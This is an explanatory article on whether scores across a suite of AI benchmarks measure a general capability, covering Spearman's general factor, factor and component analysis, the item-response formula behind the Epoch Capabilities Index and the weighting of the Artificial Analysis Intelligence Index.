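# Can scores on a suite of AI benchmarks be read as a measure of general capability?

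## What benchmarks, suites and general factors are

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers and evaluators use to compare models. A new model usually faces many benchmarks, in fields such as mathematics, programming and the natural sciences. When it scores higher than its rivals on nearly all of them, people tend to conclude that it is more capable in general. This conclusion credits the model with a property that nobody has observed, and further decisions may then rest on that property. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) describes a common sequence in which a model scores highly on tests from several fields, evaluators take the score as evidence of general reasoning, and a firm then expects a product built on the model to do professional work.

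Psychologists have argued about the same inference in human testing since 1904, when Charles Spearman proposed that a general factor underlies performance on very different mental tests. Many of the statistical methods that evaluators now apply to AI benchmark scores came out of that argument.

### Scores and constructs

The individual questions or problems in a benchmark are its items, and a model's score is usually the share of items it answers correctly. A suite (psychologists say "battery") is a collection of benchmarks that evaluators give to the same models and read together. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, uses different terms, with "evaluation" for one set of tasks and "testing run" for several.

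Even within one benchmark, equal scores can come from different behaviour. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of statistical work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a group of language models that averaged about 83 percent both on word problems about small tables of data and on judging whether logical arguments were valid. When the models attempted the same question several times, their answers were fairly consistent on the table problems but varied more on the logic problems.

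NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes automated benchmarks as a common measurement instrument. Psychologists call the attribute that a test is meant to measure, such as reasoning, a construct. Nobody can observe a construct directly. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives two examples, the ability to answer graduate-level science questions and mathematical reasoning. The first is close to what a science benchmark contains. The second is further from the test items, since a model might reach correct answers to mathematical questions in some other way, such as by recalling them. General capability, the supposed property of a model that makes it do well across many different tasks, is further still.

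Makers of psychological tests and makers of benchmarks have mostly had different aims. According to *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), psychologists try to define a construct and prove that their test measures it, while benchmark makers try to rank models by performance on tasks. A benchmark may rank models well even if no one has established what attribute the ranking reflects. This is a problem only when someone reads the ranking as an order of general capability. Construct validity concerns whether the evidence supports that reading.

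### Three claims about a score

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 chemistry questions correctly. An evaluator may claim only that the model did well on these questions. Two stronger claims are that it would do about as well on similar chemistry questions, and that it has a general ability that helped it in chemistry and would help it in other areas. Reports of benchmark results often don't distinguish between these three claims, although each needs its own evidence.

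Statisticians at NIST distinguish two kinds of accuracy. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy" is performance across the larger population of similar questions from which that set might have been drawn. When they compared the two for language models on GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of biology, physics and chemistry questions, the margins of error were wider for generalized accuracy, because a different draw of questions would have given somewhat different scores. Two models may therefore differ significantly on the benchmark's questions even when the data do not show a significant difference on questions of that kind.

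A model can also do well on benchmark questions and badly on similar ones because of contamination, meaning that the benchmark questions, or close copies, were in its training data. Questions that seem similar to a human expert may not be similar for a model. NIST found that the difficulty labels question writers gave to GPQA-Diamond items were only weakly related to how hard the items were for 22 language models.

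A further difficulty with claiming general ability is that success on one benchmark can fit several descriptions. Reynolds gives an example from law. A model that does well on a legal benchmark could be showing general legal reasoning, an ability to answer legal questions when given the relevant text, or an ability to recognize patterns in questions drawn from familiar sources. All three descriptions predict the same results on the benchmark, and adding more questions of the same kind may not distinguish them. Their predictions differ only on a different kind of task, such as writing a memo that requires the model to find and compare current legal authorities. Evidence for a general ability therefore has to come from tests that differ from one another, and Spearman looked for it in the relations among such tests.

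### Spearman's study of 1904

Spearman's tool was the correlation coefficient, written *r*, which expresses how closely two sets of scores go together. To compute it for two tests, take each test-taker's distance above or below the average on one test (*x*) and on the other (*y*). Multiply the two distances, add up the products over all test-takers, and scale the result:

r = Σxy / √(Σx² · Σy²)

If people who are above average on one test are also above average on the other, the products are mostly positive, and so is *r*. It is 1 when the two scores rise together along a straight line, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when one score falls along a straight line as the other rises. The formula uses only differences among test-takers, so a single person or AI model has no correlation between its scores. The correlation also depends on who is in the group. University students, as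 Spearman remarked, are more uniform than schoolchildren, so correlations among their abilities are smaller.

Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, first tested the 24 oldest children of a village school in Berkshire, one at a time, on telling apart musical pitches, shades of grey and weights. For each sense, he looked for the smallest difference at which a child gave about eight right answers in ten. He then obtained three rankings of the children's intelligence, one based on cleverness at school work and two, supplied by the two oldest children, based on common sense out of school. The nine correlations between the three sensory measures and the three rankings were all positive, with an average of 0.38 and a minimum of 0.25.

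At a preparatory school, Spearman compared boys' rankings in classics, French, English and mathematics with their pitch discrimination and musical ability. All fifteen correlations were again positive, from 0.40 between pitch and music to 0.83 between classics and French, though some were based on as few as 22 boys. Psychologists call this pattern, in which scores on all the tests in a suite correlate positively with one another, the positive manifold. Among 36 younger children at the village school, however, the raw correlation between pitch discrimination and intelligence was −0.25, and it became positive (0.41) only after Spearman allowed for age. He drew little from that group because the uncertainty was so large. Later psychologists have found the positive manifold many times in much larger samples.

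The pattern also occurs in machine scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports positive correlations for all fifteen pairs among six well-known benchmarks, though some of these correlations may be based on as few as five models. The correlation between a programming benchmark and a test of difficult general knowledge was only 0.04. A positive manifold means that all the correlations are positive, so it can include tests that are almost unrelated.

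Spearman inferred a common cause from positive correlations. He held that a correlation too large to be due to chance indicates something common to both sets of measurements, just as two men's fortunes rise and fall together if both own shares in the same stock. He then estimated how much the sensory tests and the measures of intelligence had in common after correcting for measurement error. For the village children, he divided the average correlation between the two groups of measures, 0.38, by the square root of the product of the average correlations within each group, 0.55 and 0.25. The result was about 1, and two checks by another formula gave similar values. He concluded that what the sensory tests have in common is also what the measures of intelligence have in common.

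Twenty-four children are a small sample for such a broad conclusion. The correction raises a modest correlation to the highest possible value, and Spearman himself warned that his formula could give too high a value when measurements supposedly of one function came from several. But he worded his conclusion carefully, writing that all branches of intellectual activity have in common "one fundamental function (or group of functions)" and that each also has a specific element. He left the nature of this function for later study. Psychologists came to call it *g*.

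### Components and common factors

A suite of twelve benchmarks has 66 pairwise correlations, and there are two standard ways to summarize them. Both use variance, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. Analysts usually rescale the scores on each benchmark to have a variance of 1, so the total variance of the twelve benchmarks is 12.

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most across test-takers, with the squares of the weights required to add up to 1. This sum is the first principal component. Its variance is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation table (an eigenvalue is the variance along one of the independent directions into which the table can be broken down). Dividing this eigenvalue by the number of tests gives the component's share of total variance. Total variance covers everything that makes scores differ, including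 luck and the peculiarities of a single test. Every correlation table has a first component, even if the tests have nothing in common.

Factor analysis starts from a hypothesis about how the scores arise. In its simplest form, each score is the sum of two parts: a common factor multiplied by a number specific to the test, called its loading, and a remainder unrelated to the other tests. The common factor is a latent variable, which the analyst infers from the scores rather than observes. It accounts only for variance that the tests share. The square of a test's loading is the proportion of its variance that the factor accounts for. Spearman, after correcting for error, put the correlation between mathematics and general intelligence at 0.86, so the common factor accounted for 74 percent of the variance and the other 26 percent was specific to mathematics. For telling weights apart, the correlation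 was 0.44, so the common factor accounted for 19 percent and the other 81 percent was specific to that task.

The hypothesis that one factor is enough implies that the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings on that factor. If two programming benchmarks correlate more strongly than this, the hypothesis fails, and another factor is needed that they share with each other but not with the rest of the suite. Analysts use "general factor" to mean the single variable that best accounts for the correlations among all the tests, and many also use the term for a first component.

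### A worked example

If every pair of twelve tests correlates at 0.79, the first component weights the tests equally, at 1/√12 each. The tests' own variances contribute 1/12 each to the variance of this weighted sum, for a total of 1, and the correlations between tests add 11 × 0.79 = 8.69. The largest eigenvalue is therefore 9.69. Dividing it by 12 gives 0.81, so the first component accounts for about 81 percent of the total variance.

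For *k* tests that all correlate at a positive *r*, the same reasoning gives a largest eigenvalue of 1 + (k − 1)r. Dividing this eigenvalue by *k* gives the first component's share of the variance. A common factor's share in the same table is *r*.

| Number of tests | Correlation of every pair | Largest eigenvalue | First component's share | Common factor's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.79 | 9.69 | 81% | 79% |
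| 6 | 0.61 | 4.05 | 68% | 61% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 1.80 | 36% | 20% |
| 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 20% | 0% |

The row with six tests uses the average correlation among Spearman's six measures at the preparatory school. The choice of method makes little difference in a large suite with high correlations. With five weakly related tests, the component accounts for nearly twice as much of the variance as the factor does. With five unrelated tests, the component still accounts for a fifth of the variance, even though the tests have no common factor.

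Actual correlations are never all equal, but the division works the same way. *AGC-Bench* (2026), a test of machine creativity, covers 83 models in six domains and reports a largest eigenvalue of 4.89, which divided by six gives 81.5 percent. When the same analysis was run on 1,000 tables of random numbers, the largest eigenvalue was no higher than 1.53 in 95 percent of them, so the creativity scores are evidently far more correlated than random numbers would be. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) instead extracted a common factor from the scores of 156 language models on ten benchmarks, and it accounted for 75 percent of the variance. The two percentages are not directly comparable because the first includes variance specific to single domains, which a common factor leaves out.

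The example used only the number of tests and their correlations, so the 81 percent figure does not show why the scores are correlated. A single ability used in all twelve tests could produce an eigenvalue of 9.69. So could many small skills, if the tests drew on overlapping sets of them, or developers working to improve each new model on all twelve tests at once.

### Four views of what the scores mean

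People who accept the same table of correlations disagree about how to interpret it. Some hold that the general factor reflects a real general capability, which models have to different degrees and which explains their performance across many tests. Operationalists, following the physicist Percy Bridgman and the psychologist Edwin Boring, hold that a score measures only performance on the test. Others, drawing on Godfrey Thomson's rival explanation of Spearman's correlations, regard the general factor as a convenient summary of many overlapping abilities rather than a trait itself. Still others think capability is a profile of distinct strengths and weaknesses, so a model needs several scores and a single number misdescribes it.

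## How capability indices turn many scores into one number

A capability index combines an AI model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It treats benchmark scores as signs of a capability that nobody can observe directly, and estimates that capability with a statistical formula. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes the Intelligence Index, which is a weighted average of benchmark scores. The two methods rest on different assumptions, which affects what a reader may conclude from each number.

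### Comparing models that took different tests

A simple average compares models fairly only if they have all taken the same benchmarks. Models from different years rarely have, because benchmarks soon become too easy. In results that Epoch AI collected, OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, scored 92 percent on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 1 percent on a mock version of a US mathematics competition. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 87 percent on the same competition problems and 25 percent on FrontierMath, a much harder benchmark. Later models can improve only a little on GPT-4's GSM8K score, and FrontierMath would be far too hard for GPT-4.

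Schools face a similar problem when students sit different exams. Psychologists developed item response theory to separate a person's ability from the test's difficulty, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science*. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the probability of a correct answer depends only on the test-taker's ability minus the question's difficulty.

When all models answer the same questions, this method adds little to an average. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) compared language models' estimated abilities on one dataset with their average scores. The two correlated at 0.99 and gave the same ranking. This agreement is expected, because in the Rasch model the number of correct answers contains all the information the answers give about ability. The method becomes useful when models have answered different questions.

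### The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI applies item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula for the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b*:

score(m, b) = s(a_b(C_m − D_b)), where s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is the benchmark's slope. The logistic function *s* turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Its graph is an S-shaped curve, flat at both ends and steepest in the middle. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50 percent.

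Take a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty of 140. For a model with a capability of 130, the difference is −10, the slope turns it into −1, and s(−1) is 0.27. Each further gain of 10 points has this effect:

| Capability | a(C − D) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | −1 | 27% |
| 140 | 0 | 50% |
| 150 | 1 | 73% |
| 160 | 2 | 88% |
| 170 | 3 | 95% |

An increase in capability from 140 to 150 adds 23 percentage points to the benchmark score, but an increase from 160 to 170 adds only 7. A benchmark is therefore most informative about models whose capability is close to its difficulty.

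The slope determines how wide that informative range is. In Epoch AI's estimates, a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML and a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model's expected score rises from 20 to 80 percent over about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at distinguishing models of similar capability, but only within its narrower range.

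### How overlapping results link models

Epoch AI can compare two models that share no benchmarks as long as other models connect them. Suppose an old model took only an easy benchmark, a new model took only a hard one, and a third model took both. Both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1. The third model scored 73 percent on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 10 points above that benchmark's difficulty. It scored 27 percent on the hard benchmark, so its capability is 10 points below that benchmark's difficulty. The hard benchmark is therefore 20 points more difficult than the easy one. If the old model scored 50 percent on the easy benchmark and the new model scored 50 percent on the hard one, each model's capability equals its benchmark's difficulty, so the new model is 20 points more capable.

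This conclusion depends heavily on the third model. Suppose its developer had trained it on tasks like those in the hard benchmark, and it had scored 50 percent there instead of 27. The estimated gap between the benchmarks would then be 10 points. The estimated gap between the old and new models would also shrink to 10 points, even though neither model's scores had changed.

Many overlapping results reduce such distortions. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models. Epoch AI runs 13 benchmarks itself, takes scores for 32 from public leaderboards, and uses developers' reports for the other 14. Developers may publish only flattering results, which is one reason Epoch AI does not rely on their reports alone. A model enters the calculation only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 percent, where the curve is steep enough for a score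 to be informative.

Nobody knows the slopes and difficulties in advance, so a computer estimates them at the same time as the capabilities, finding values that fit all the scores. The calculation doesn't use release dates or the amount of computing power behind a model, so an upward trend in capability over time comes from the scores.

### Corrections and uncertainty

Epoch AI adjusts scores for guessing before the calculation. On a multiple-choice benchmark with four options, random guessing gives 25 percent, so 25 percent counts as zero. If *g* is the score from guessing, the corrected score is (raw score − g) / (1 − g). A raw score of 70 percent becomes 45/75, or 60 percent.

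A similar correction allows for faulty questions. The first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43 percent of the questions in its three lower tiers, so the maximum score there is 57 percent. A raw score of 40 percent then counts as about 70 percent. When a model has several results on one benchmark, for instance at different levels of effort, Epoch AI keeps the highest. The ECI therefore reflects a model's performance near its best, which may be better than what a typical user gets.

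The method for estimating uncertainty has changed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, found the values that minimized the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. A model's error bar showed how far its capability could move before the fit became 5 percent worse. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced the current method to give the uncertainty a better justification.

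The Bayesian calculation begins with a wide range of possible values for each quantity and gives more weight to combinations that make the observed scores likely. It produces thousands of plausible combinations, each with a capability value for every model. A model's ECI is the average of its capability values, and its 90 percent interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5 percent. An analyst can compare two models by counting how many combinations give one a higher value than the other.

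The calculation allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. If σ is a benchmark's noise at an expected score of 50 percent, the noise at an expected score μ is 2σ√(μ(1 − μ)). For example, if σ is 10 percentage points, the noise at an expected score of 90 percent is 6 points.

The resulting intervals can be wider than the gaps between leading models. In scores that Epoch AI published in 2026, Claude Fable 5 had an ECI of 162.5 (interval 159.3 to 165.8) and Claude Opus 5 had 161.6 (interval 158.9 to 164.7). One weak model from 2023, with an ECI of 54, had a much wider interval, from 33 to 72.

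Under the formula, only an infinitely capable model would have an expected score of 100 percent, so Epoch AI replaces perfect scores with 99.9 percent. With a slope of 0.1, a score of 99.9 percent on its own would place a model 69 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99 percent would place it 46 points above. A model's other scores limit the effect, but Tim H (2026) reports in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of replacement value still matters.

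All these intervals are valid only if the formula is right. They account for noise in the scores, but not for the possibility that models have several distinct abilities that one number cannot describe. Ho and colleagues assumed for simplicity that capabilities fit a single number, but write that this is "of course not the case".

### The scale of the ECI

The zero point and the unit of the ECI are conventions. The formula uses only the difference C − D, so adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction. Dividing all of them by some number *k*, and multiplying every slope by *k*, changes nothing either:

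ka(C/k − D/k) = a(C − D)

In the earlier example, a model at 150 had an expected score of 73 percent on a benchmark with difficulty 140 and slope 0.1. If we subtract 140 from the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, divide both results by 10, and multiply the slope by 10, the model is at 1, the benchmark is at 0, and the slope is 1. The expected score is still 73 percent.

Someone therefore has to choose a scale. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a benchmark of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, to 0 and its slope to 1. On their scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 had 2.65. For the ECI, Epoch AI instead set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. These two scores have no uncertainty, since every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

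The ratio of two index scores doesn't measure how much more capable one model is than another, because the ratio depends on the scale. GPT-5's score of 150 is 15 percent higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130, but on the earlier scale the difference is 46 percent. A score of 150 also has no built-in relation to human performance, although an evaluator could try to place people on the scale by giving them the same benchmarks.

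Differences on the ECI have a more definite meaning, because a given gain in C changes a(C − D) for a particular benchmark by the same amount wherever on the scale it occurs. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

However, equal steps on this scale count as equal gains in capability only because the formula puts C directly into the logistic function. Suppose an analyst replaces each capability C with X = e^(C/10) and each difficulty D with Y = e^(D/10). For a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, the expected score becomes X / (X + Y), which is always the same as before. A model at 150 is 20 points above a model at 130 on the first scale, but on the second its capability is 7.4 times as large. Steady growth of 14 points a year on the first scale is fourfold growth every year on the second. Both scales fit the benchmark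 scores equally well, so the scores can't show which pattern is the true one.

Epoch AI has compared the ECI with the "time horizon" measured by METR, an evaluation organization. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take people. When the ECI was new, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a gain of 20 points would be a 16-fold increase.

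The distances between models can also be less stable than their order. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used benchmark results to estimate the quality of AI models, and found that the price of AI of a given quality fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about 52 percent. Zhu then left out benchmarks that showed signs of contamination. The ranking of models hardly changed (the agreement was 0.998 out of 1), but the annual change in the price index moved by 0.49 log points, which a comparison of rankings alone would have missed.

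ECI scores can also change when Epoch AI recalculates them with new data. Between an earlier fit with 39 benchmarks and a later one, the score of Falcon-180B, a 2023 model, fell from 114.0 to 111.7, and GPT-4's rose from 125.7 to 126.2.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of its Intelligence Index in October 2026. It runs every model on the same nine evaluations, so it does not need to link models through overlapping results. The evaluations fall into four categories, each with a quarter of the weight:

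| Category | Evaluations and weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work (25%) | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding (25%) | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
| Science (25%) | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt v2 (hard subset) 10% |
| General (25%) | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

Evaluations with private questions or answers make up 60 percent of the index, more than half for the first time. Keeping them private makes contamination less likely but makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

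Most of the nine evaluations already produce a score between 0 and 1. AA-Briefcase, in which models work through business projects, produces an Elo rating, as used in chess, mainly from comparisons between pairs of submissions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* converts this rating by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, then limits the result to between 0 and 1. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a rating of 1812 when version 5 came out, which converts to 0.656. At a weight of 15 percent, that contributes 9.8 points to the index.

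The divisor of 2,000 acts as a hidden weight. A lead of 200 rating points on AA-Briefcase adds 1.5 points to a model's index score. If Artificial Analysis divided by 1,000 instead, the same lead would add 3 points, although the published weight would still be 15 percent.

How much to penalize wrong answers is also a choice. AA-Omniscience tests factual knowledge, and 10 of its 15 points of weight go to the share of correct answers. The other 5 reward models for not giving false answers to questions they can't answer correctly. An index for users who care mainly about reliability might reverse those weights.

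The Intelligence Index is less suited to comparisons over many years. Artificial Analysis replaces evaluations as models improve, and scores from different versions of the index are not on the same scale. With version 5, for example, the gap between the leading model and the best open-weights model (one whose parameters anyone can download now or soon) grew from 3 points to 12. Globaia, which runs an online risk dashboard, stopped using the index in November 2026 because version 5 had re-scored only the newest models. It switched to the ECI, which goes back to 2023.

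Artificial Analysis introduced a separate Progress Index alongside version 5 to deal with this problem. It uses item response theory to put models released years apart on one continuous scale, so it is built more like the ECI than like the Intelligence Index.

### How a change of weights can reverse a ranking

In a weighted average, the order of two models may depend on the weights. Consider two invented models with scores in the four categories of the Intelligence Index:

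| | Knowledge work | Coding | Science | General | Equal weights | Ten points moved to coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 70 | 50 | 60 | 52 | 58 | 56 |
| Second model | 60 | 62 | 58 | 48 | 57 | 57.2 |

At equal weights, the first model leads by 58 to 57. If ten percentage points of weight move from knowledge work to coding, the weights become 15, 35, 25 and 25 percent, and the second model leads by 57.2 to 56 with the same underlying scores.

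The first model is 10 points ahead in knowledge work and 12 behind in coding, so each percentage point of weight moved from knowledge work to coding reduces its overall lead by 0.22 points. Moving about 4.5 percentage points eliminates its 1-point lead. If it were ahead in all four categories, no choice of weights could put it behind.

The actual leaders in October 2026 were just as close. Claude Opus 5.5 had 58 and GPT-6 Astra had 57. Opus 5.5 was ahead on FrontierCode 2.0, by 46 percent to 42, and behind on Terminal-Bench-Science, by 59 percent to 63. The two models would tie if about 12.5 percentage points of weight, nearly all of FrontierCode's share, moved to Terminal-Bench-Science, so this lead is less fragile than the invented one. Still, six different models led at least one of the nine evaluations, so other changes of weight could favour other models.

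### Reflective and formative indices

Psychologists call a measurement reflective if the attribute being measured causes the scores. For example, a fever raises the readings of several thermometers because they all reflect the same body temperature. In a formative index, the components instead make up the quantity. A consumer price index combines the prices of rent, food and fuel according to how much households spend on each, which doesn't require a hidden variable that raises all these prices together.

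The ECI's formula is reflective, meaning that a model's capability determines its expected score on every benchmark, whereas the Intelligence Index is formative, so the scores define the index. If one capability causes all the scores, models that do well on one benchmark should tend to do well on the others. A formative index doesn't require this correlation, because a weighted average of coding and science scores would remain meaningful even if the two were unrelated, just as a price index remains meaningful when rent rises and fuel becomes cheaper.

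If someone removes a benchmark from a reflective index, the remaining benchmarks still measure the same capability, only less precisely. In a formative index, the removal changes what the index measures, just as a price index without rent would no longer describe the cost of living.

In a formative index, the weights should follow from the index's purpose. Artificial Analysis' *能力指数方法论*, a Chinese-language guide to its indices for particular occupations, bases the weights on how often each ability occurs in a field's real tasks. For finance and accounting, business knowledge and longer office tasks each receive 30 percent. In the ECI, by contrast, the fit determines how much each benchmark contributes. A model's estimate depends more on a steep, low-noise benchmark whose difficulty is near the model's capability than on a noisy benchmark that is far too easy.

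The quality of a reflective index also depends on which benchmarks people choose to include. Epoch AI aims for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy. If it added ten programming benchmarks, the estimated capability would probably move closer to programming ability, even though nobody had set a weight for programming.

A reflective formula does not establish that a general capability exists. It gives every model a value of C whether or not one ability caused its scores, much as every correlation table has a first principal component. Epoch AI compares the ECI to an IQ test and says it is meant to capture "a broad, underlying capability", but its introduction to the method also calls the single number "over-simplified". Artificial Analysis makes a more modest claim for its Intelligence Index, calling it "a helpful synthesis", but its *AI Trends*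 describes the company's Progress Index as an estimate of "general capability".

A reader can use the Intelligence Index as a summary without assuming that a general capability exists, provided the weights suit the reader's purpose. Reading the ECI as a measure of general capability requires evidence that a common ability explains the scores and that other suitable benchmarks would give similar results.

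### Who uses the numbers

Researchers use capability indices to measure the pace of progress. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best score among non-reasoning models had risen by 6 points a year. Ho and colleagues used their version of the index to forecast future capabilities and to estimate how much less computing power developers need each year to reach the same level. In simulated data, their method could detect a doubling of the pace of progress within two to three months. All these uses require the index to rank models correctly and the gaps between their scores to be meaningful.

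Analysts also use the indices to compare companies and countries. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 one of 164, though Fable 5.1 scores higher on a separate index for software engineering. Artificial Analysis uses its Progress Index to compare the United States with China and to track the price of reaching a fixed level of capability.

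*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), published by the UK government's AI Security Institute, applied the same statistics to the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. The researchers summarised the results with three factors rather than one number. These factors, which they interpreted as strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness and harm that depends on context, explained most of the differences between models. For several benchmarks, about ten questions chosen to suit each model were enough to estimate that model's score, which cut the cost of testing by 97 to 99 percent.

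AI laboratories report capability indices in their system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method, according to *Epoch AI*, a page in an online guide to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Its version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Both indices use the same kind of formula, but few results connect the internal benchmarks with the public ones, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the ECI scores Epoch AI publishes.

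## The case that the scores measure one general capability

People who think an index such as the ECI measures one general capability point to the pattern of the scores and to what developers know about training.

In this view, a model can have general capability without reaching human level. In 2024 the psychologists Gignac and Szodorai proposed that "artificial general intelligence" should refer to the positive manifold, the tendency of scores on different tests to correlate positively, since general intelligence in people appears among low scorers as well as high scorers. Under that definition, an evaluator can try to measure how much general capability a model has, even if the amount is small.

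### How the argument runs

The argument starts from the observation that tests of different subjects rank models in a similar order. A model that solves more programming problems than other models usually also answers more medical questions correctly, although the two tests share little content.

Each test has peculiarities, such as its choice of topics, that help some models and hurt others. These differ from test to test, so they largely cancel when an evaluator combines many scores, while whatever the tests share adds up. The simplest explanation of what they share is a single common cause, which would account for all 66 positive correlations among twelve tests. If that cause exists, the combined score is an estimate of it.

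The cancelling can be calculated. Suppose one factor *g* makes every pair of tests correlate at *r*. On a scale where each test's variance is 1, a model's score on test *i* is

score_i = √r · g + √(1 − r) · e_i

where e_i is the part peculiar to that test. When an evaluator adds up *k* tests, the contribution of *g* grows in proportion to *k*, but that of the unrelated remainders grows only in proportion to √k. The correlation between the total score and *g* is therefore

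√(kr / (1 + (k − 1)r))

| Correlation of every pair | 1 test | 3 tests | 12 tests | 50 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.98 | above 0.99 |
| 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

Tests that are poor measures of *g* on their own make a good measure together if there are enough of them and the other influences on their scores are unrelated to each other. If fifty tests are all multiple choice, skill at multiple choice does not average out, and the total score measures it along with *g*.

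### The study of 591 models

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) applied the methods of human intelligence research to language models. Ilić and Gignac downloaded scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and results. Many of these models were slight variations on others, which might have inflated the correlations. After several rounds of filtering, 591 models remained. Two larger samples with looser filters gave very similar results.

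The researchers chose 12 tests to represent four abilities that psychologists distinguish in people: reasoning about unfamiliar problems, mathematical knowledge, reading, and knowledge of particular subjects. In one test, a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Others contain mathematical word problems, passages about European history, or questions on genetics and clinical medicine. All 66 correlations between pairs of tests were positive, averaging 0.73 and ranging from 0.35 to 0.99.

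Ilić and Gignac planned to fit a hierarchy, with a general factor at the top, four narrower factors below it and three tests under each. This model failed because the estimated leftover variance for two of the narrower factors was negative, which is impossible. A single factor also fitted poorly. They then used a bifactor model, in which every test depends directly on the general factor and some tests also depend on a second factor unrelated to it. The second factor covered reading and subject knowledge. The model also allowed for extra similarity within three pairs of tests, and it fitted acceptably.

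The general factor accounted for 65.6 percent of the variance, and loadings on it averaged 0.81. The highest loading, 0.96, was for a set of questions on statistics, algebra and econometrics. The researchers built this model after others had failed on the same data, so its good fit is weak evidence for its exact structure. The evidence for a strong common element depends less on the choice of model, because when they extracted two factors freely, the two still correlated at 0.78.

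Human test scores are less closely related. The average correlation among varied mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variance. Measurement error explains only part of the difference. Ilić and Gignac put the reliability of human subtests (the share of variance that is not error) at about 0.75 to 0.80 in practice, compared with a median of 0.97 for their machine tests. Dividing the correlations by these reliabilities raises the human figure to between 0.56 and 0.67 and the machine figure to about 0.75.

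A narrow choice of tests may explain some of the rest. Nine of the 12 came from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and none tested spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. But narrowness probably doesn't explain all of it, because the verbal parts of the Wechsler scales, which are standard intelligence tests, correlate with one another at only 0.55 to 0.60.

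Larger models also tended to score higher on the general factor. Across 577 models, its correlation with the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) was 0.54. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that.

Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it was intelligence or achievement. The positive correlations between scores are consistent with either. A student who has studied every subject on the syllabus will do well in all the exams without necessarily being good at unfamiliar problems, and the same could be true of language models, which are trained on a great deal of material. If the factor is achievement, a high score is still evidence of competence across many familiar subjects, but weaker evidence about tasks unlike anything in the training data.

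### Evidence from newer models

Half of the models in that sample had about 7 billion parameters or fewer, and many of its tests are now too easy for leading models. Epoch AI has since compared newer benchmarks in pairs, using rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the models, because a benchmark's scores flatten out as models approach the maximum. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. If shared content were the main reason for the agreement, the correlation between categories should be much lower than the correlation within them. Epoch AI cites this agreement as its reason for building an index around a single capability.

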